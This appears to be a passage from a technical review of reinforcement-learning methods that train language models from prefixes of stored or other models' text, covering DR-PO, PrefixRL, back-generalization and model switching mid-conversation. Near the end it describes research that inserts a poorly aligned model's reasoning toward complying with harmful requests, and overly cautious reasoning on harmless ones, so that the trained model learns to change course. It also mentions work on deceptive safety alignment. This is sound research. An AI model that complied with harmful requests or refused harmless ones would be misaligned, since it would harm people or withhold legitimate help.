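A trainer can also combine the two kinds of data. Suh and colleagues propose cutting off a real conversation at any turn, having the policy reply, and simulating only the next few exchanges. The idea comes from robotics and control, where a learned model of the world is often accurate for a few steps but unreliable after many.

In a five-reply conversation with a simulator error of 0.1 per message, the tighter form of Theorem 3.2 limits the total error to 1.0 times the maximum reward, or 0.2 per reply. For a continuation with two replies and one simulated message between them, the limit is 0.1, or 0.05 per reply.

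In the dinner example, one simulated message is enough to show the benefit of asking about allergies first. Zhang, Knox and Choi also looked only one exchange ahead in their work on clarifying questions, and found a clear benefit.

Short continuations of stored prefixes leave most of the covariate shift in place, especially late in a conversation, because the prefix still contains the old model's turns. They also miss strategies whose benefits take longer to appear. Gao and colleagues' MT-MIXED runs already continued stored prefixes with a simulator, but always to the end of the conversation, so they don't show how long the simulated part should be.

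*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes software that branches conversations by saving the full state before each user turn, then returning to that point and trying a different user message. The software is meant for testing agents, but training could reuse prefixes in the same way to avoid regenerating the early turns.

Suh and colleagues haven't tested short continuations. They also suggest occasionally having real people talk to the updated assistant and retraining the simulator on those conversations, as DAgger retrains on new labels from an expert. This would also refresh the stored prefixes, but it would require the human conversations that simulation was meant to replace.

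## When do prefixes from another model help?

Prefixes from another model have so far mostly been a problem to correct or tolerate, but reinforcement learning researchers have long deliberately started training from situations the policy didn't reach itself. This works best when the policy rarely reaches useful situations alone and the prefix comes from a source that reached one. Ordinary chat seldom meets those conditions, but an assistant that takes over other models' conversations still needs practice with their text.

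### Starting where the policy can't yet get

A policy that always starts from the opening message learns only from the prefixes it reaches. If it never gets into a promising position, it never earns a reward for using one. Kakade and Langford's algorithm therefore trains from a restart distribution, a chosen set of starting states that should cover the ones a good policy would visit. If ρ is this distribution, α the share of training that starts from it, and V^π(s) the reward to expect when π continues from s, the objective becomes

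$$J_{\text{mix}}(\pi) = (1-\alpha)\,J(\pi) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho}\,[\,V^{\pi}(s)\,]$$

Static-prefix training is roughly the case where α is 1, ρ is a chat log, and V covers only the next reply.

Suppose a policy has to guess a code of 30 binary digits and gets a reward only if the whole code is right. Starting from nothing, it needs about a billion attempts on average. If it is given the first 29 digits, half of its guesses succeed, so it soon learns the last digit. It can then start after 28 digits, then 27, and learn the code backwards. *Reuse your FLOPs* uses a puzzle of this kind to prove that training from the beginning can take exponentially many attempts where training from prefixes doesn't. But a trainer who has the code could also train the policy to copy it, so the puzzle shows an advantage over unaided exploration, not over imitation.

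### Restarts in preference training

Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, brought restarts to preference training. Their method, DR-PO, changes one step of PPO:

1. Pick a stored text at random and cut it at a random point.
2. Have the current policy write the rest.
3. Score the result with a reward model and update the policy on the part it wrote, with the usual KL penalty.

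In theory, with enough data and rounds, the policy ends up about as good as any policy that the stored data covers.

The main test was summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, starting from partial summaries written by people. GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to the human ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for PPO and 52.6% for DPO, averaged over three runs. The starting model won only 31.6% of these comparisons, so the human summaries were good enough for it to learn from at first, and the trained model still surpassed them.

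Chang and colleagues also varied α, the share of summaries that started from a human prefix:

| Share from human prefixes | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0% (PPO) | 60.7% |
| 25% | 61.7% |
| 50% | 66.5% |
| 75% | 64.3% |
| 100% | 68.5% |

Each figure comes from one run and 600 test posts, so it has a standard error of about two points. The difference between the highest and lowest figures is probably real, but the order of those in between isn't informative. The policy also did better than PPO on news articles, which it had never trained on, so the human prefixes don't seem to have limited it to one dataset.

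DR-PO also beat PPO at three model sizes on Anthropic's HH dialogues. The task there is to write one reply to a stored dialogue, so the earlier assistant turns were part of the prompt for both methods. The comparison therefore can't show whether those turns help.

### PrefixRL: finishing solutions to hard problems

The strongest results come from mathematical reasoning, where the problem of never earning a reward is most severe. Since GRPO learns only from differences within a group of answers, it learns nothing when all G answers are right or all are wrong. If each answer is right with probability p, this happens with probability

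$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If each answer has a 1% chance of success, all eight answers fail in 92% of groups. If a helpful prefix raises that chance to 20%, all eight fail in 17% of groups.

*Reuse your FLOPs* selected 1,000 problems that Llama-3.1-8B, after extra training on reasoning, had failed in all 512 attempts. The researchers then kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem, and cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. The policy trained on the 3,000 resulting prefixes and the 1,000 original problems together, with updates only on the text it had just written.

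The most important comparison is with imitation, because both methods use the same solutions. The strongest alternative was to fine-tune the model on the solutions and then run ordinary reinforcement learning. With the same total computation, including the computation used to find the solutions, PrefixRL solved over 45 percentage points more of the original training problems, without prefixes, with Llama and 30 points more with a Qwen model. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, PrefixRL raised Llama's first-try accuracy from 38.2% to 61.3%, 12 points above the imitation method.

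Fine-tuning on so few solutions had made the model's next-token choices nearly deterministic, and after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the share of problems it could solve within 64 tries began to fall. A larger set of solutions would reduce this problem but cost more to collect. Importance weighting also did badly. The stored solutions were so unlikely under the current policy that the weights on their tokens could be as small as 0.001, and training became unstable.

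The paper also proves that adding prefixes doesn't change the goal. Any policy that does best on the prefixed and original problems together also does best on the original ones. The proof assumes that every prefix comes from a correct solution and that one optimal policy could have written all of them, so that policy gets the highest possible score on both kinds of problem. Chat logs break this assumption. In the "are you sure?" example, no optimal assistant would have written the old model's wrong answers, and the prefixes pull a policy away from its goal if it can't check answers.

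### Why practice on endings improves beginnings

The gain on problems without a prefix is surprising, since a model could get better at finishing solutions without learning to start them well. *Reuse your FLOPs* calls this transfer "back-generalization" and tests it by training only on prefixed problems. Accuracy rose first for prefixes about as long as those in training, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems with no prefix. When the training prefixes were all very long, the transfer took up to 800 steps.

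The evidence suggests that prefixes help through more than stitching, in which the model learns to finish from certain points and benefits whenever it happens to reach one of them. On one problem, over half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model at first used it in about 90% of its continuations. Training made the model drop the theorem in favour of another approach that it had used less than 2% of the time. Its answers without a prefix changed in the same way, although it had never trained on those. A policy with separate parameters for each prefix couldn't do this, so the transfer depends on parameters that many prefixes share.

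A second experiment put a solved problem about friendships in a group of 300 people before an unsolved one about scheduling games between 30 teams. Both can be solved by counting connections in a network. After training, the model solved the scheduling problem within four tries 63% of the time, compared with 18% after training on that problem alone. It also solved the friendship problem 60% of the time, although it hadn't been trained to answer it. It wasn't reciting the solution it had seen, since that solution remained very unlikely under the trained model. When the two problems were unrelated, adding the solved one did not produce a similar gain.

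The experiments cover a handful of problems. The paper offers only a speculative explanation: long reasoning often backtracks, so a model continuing another model's solution may give up on it, return to something like the starting point, and earn a reward from there.

### A stronger source works better

Llama gained about as much from prefixes by Qwen3-4B as from its own, but the transfer was less robust. When all the Qwen prefixes were long, Llama improved little on problems with short prefixes or none, even after 800 steps. With long prefixes of its own, it had eventually improved on those problems.

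Llama's prefixes helped Qwen less than Qwen's helped Llama, on both the training problems and AIME. They also took more computation to collect, because Llama was worse at finding correct solutions. *Reuse your FLOPs* suggests that a more capable model's partial solutions contain better intermediate steps. If so, prefixes from old chat logs may help less, because they usually come from the less capable model.

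An earlier version of the same model can still be a useful source of prefixes, because training makes a model stop using some approaches. In *Thinking Seeds*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026) had an earlier checkpoint write the first half of each solution and the final model write the rest. The pair solved more of the hard benchmark problems than the final model alone when given eight or more tries per problem, but had no consistent advantage with fewer tries.

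Yang and colleagues' training method uses the same idea. Every eight steps, for example, the current model writes solutions for the next eight batches. The first batch is ordinary on-policy training. For the other seven, the program cuts each solution partway through, and the latest version of the model finishes it. In the mixture above, α is 7/8. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 51.2 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 48.3 with ordinary training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model gained only 0.7 points, which Yang and colleagues say may be within the variation between runs, since they trained each configuration once. They also reported the best of several settings for each model.

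These prefixes are at most seven updates old, while a chat log may be several model generations old. The experiment therefore supports reusing a model's own recent text more than it supports using another model's.

### Continue the text or copy it?

Training can use a prefix only as context, or it can also make the model more likely to produce the prefix's words. Yang and colleagues compared the two on programming problems. Ordinary training scored 48.6, training on the prefix's words as well scored 50.2, and using the prefix only as context scored 52.2. They conclude that a model should learn to continue from another model's prefix without learning to imitate it.

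Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Prefixes*, found the opposite. Their student was Qwen3-1.7B, and the much larger MiniMax-M2.1 supplied the prefixes. The tasks were games in which the model acts over many turns: crafting objects from recipes (TextCraft), moving around a grid (BabyAI) and doing household chores (ALFWorld). The program replays the teacher's first few actions to recreate the situation, and the student takes over. Replay-GRPO trains only the student's part, while Prefix-GRPO also trains the student on the teacher's actions. The figures are average success rates in percent:

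| Training | TextCraft | BabyAI | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no prefixes | 64.9 | 93.5 | 63.6 |
| Replay-GRPO | 66.3 | 92.9 | 52.6 |
| Prefix-GRPO | 81.6 | 94.3 | 70.3 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 86.6 | 94.9 | 74.3 |

Starting from the teacher's positions made almost no difference on two games and lowered performance by 11 points on the third. Also copying the teacher more than made up for this, but plain imitation followed by GRPO did better still on all three. Prefix-GRPO had the highest chance of at least one success in eight tries, but its lead over the best alternative was about a point or less. Most of these results come from single runs.

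Prefix-GRPO trains the student on the teacher's words in a way that is close to imitation. It weights this update by the absolute value of the learning signal from the student's continuation, so it pushes the student towards the teacher's actions even when the continuation went badly. This makes sense when the teacher is much better than the student and the student hasn't yet learned the game. It makes less sense when the text comes from a model of similar ability, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and still less when it comes from a weaker one.

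Static-prefix training with PPO or GRPO already leaves the old model's turns out of the loss, which is the right choice when the logs come from a weaker model. Fine-tuning on every assistant turn in an old conversation trains the new model to imitate the old one.

### How far the analogy with conversations goes

A half-finished conversation is a valid starting state, just as a half-finished proof is. The user's messages don't change this, because a real person wrote them in response to the conversation so far. But ordinary chat lacks several things that make PrefixRL work.

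If a maths solution ends in the correct answer, a trainer knows that its prefix can lead to one. Chat logs have no such check. A trainer could keep only conversations that ended well, but users rarely say whether a conversation went well.

Prefixes from another model are also less necessary for chat, because a reward model gives even two mediocre replies slightly different scores, so a group of replies nearly always provides some signal. Never finding a reward is a problem only for rare behaviours, such as asking a clarifying question whose benefit appears three turns later.

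Restarts could be most valuable for those behaviours, but a policy needs a user to finish a conversation, unlike a proof, which it can finish alone. Starting just after a clarifying question also teaches the policy to use the answer, but not to ask the question. Back-generalization might teach it to ask, but no one seems to have tested this across turns that a user has already answered. A model also can't take back a message it has already sent, whereas it can restart a proof by backtracking in its reasoning.

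Prefixes used only as context brought little or no benefit in the games in Wang and colleagues' study, which resemble conversations more than proofs do because the environment responds after every turn. The closest test in dialogue is Gao and colleagues' REBEL-MT-MIXED run with a simulated user. Finishing stored conversations worked better there than scoring only the next reply, but not as well as REFUEL, which starts from the policy's own prefixes.

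Bad prefixes can also be useful as practice in recovering. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies this to safety. For a harmful request, the training program inserts reasoning from a poorly aligned model that has begun to comply. For a harmless one, it inserts overly cautious reasoning. The model being trained gets a high reward only if it changes course, and the paper reports that the improvement carries over to ordinary requests with nothing inserted. Kumar and colleagues found in their work on self-correction that practice on stored mistakes didn't carry over to the model's own mistakes, so this kind of practice may not work in general. The safety method differs in that the model writes its own recoveries during reinforcement learning.

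A policy could also do well on such examples just by contradicting whatever comes before. Ordinary examples in the mixture discourage this, because the policy's own reasoning is usually sound. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning into half of its training data and rewards the quality of the reasoning that follows, as well as the final answer.

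### When a conversation changes hands

Sometimes an assistant will have to continue another model's conversation after deployment. Partway through a conversation, a product may upgrade its model, switch to a cheaper one because demand is high, or let the user choose a new one. Training without prefixes from other models would then create a mismatch between training and deployment.

In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every assistant turn except the last, which a second model wrote. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks, and compared each result with the second model's score when it had written every turn.

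On CoQA, a set of linked questions about a short text, 16 of the 72 switches made a statistically significant difference, compared with about four expected by chance. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse after every other model, by up to 4.5 points, while Qwen-2.5-72B did better after every other model, by up to 3.2 points. The models can see the text throughout, so Khraishi and colleagues suggest that they sometimes stick to earlier answers instead of checking them against the text.

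The effects were larger on Multi-IF, where users add formatting and other instructions over three turns. GPT-5-nano gained 13 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the first two replies, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost nearly eight when GPT-5-nano had written them. But a better first model also raises the Multi-IF score directly, by following the early instructions better, so CoQA is the fairer test of the effect of switching models.

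So a model can do better with another model's turns than with its own, even without special training. The study tested finished models whose training data isn't public, so it can't show whether training on such turns would have kept the others from doing worse. Finding out would require training copies of one assistant with different shares of old prefixes, then testing each copy on both its own conversations and ones it takes over. No such experiment on dialogue appears to have been published by December 2026.

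The "are you sure?" example gives an idea of what it might find. With the same error rates as before (60% for the old model, 20% for the new policy), the table shows what the policy would score on each kind of prefix after training on a mixture, depending on whether it can check answers at all:

| Share of old prefixes in training | No check: own prefixes | No check: old prefixes | 70% accurate check: own prefixes | 70% accurate check: old prefixes |
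|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 100% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If the policy can't check answers, old prefixes don't harm its performance on its own conversations until they make up more than 75% of the training mixture. With the 70% accurate check, the harm starts at 25%, because the policy then begins to rely on its check, but performance drops much less. The best share of old prefixes in training is the share the assistant will encounter in use. For example, if another model began one in ten of the conversations the assistant handles, a policy with the 70% accurate check averages 0.76 after training on 10% old prefixes and 0.70 after training on 50%.

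The trade-off exists only because the policy applies one rule to both kinds of prefix. Khraishi and colleagues recommend that operators record which model wrote each turn, and suggest adding a short instruction where the model changes. If training data labelled turns this way, the policy in the example could keep its own answers and check the old model's, which would raise its average to 0.79. Labels might work better than leaving the model to recognise the other model's text by its style, but this is also untested.
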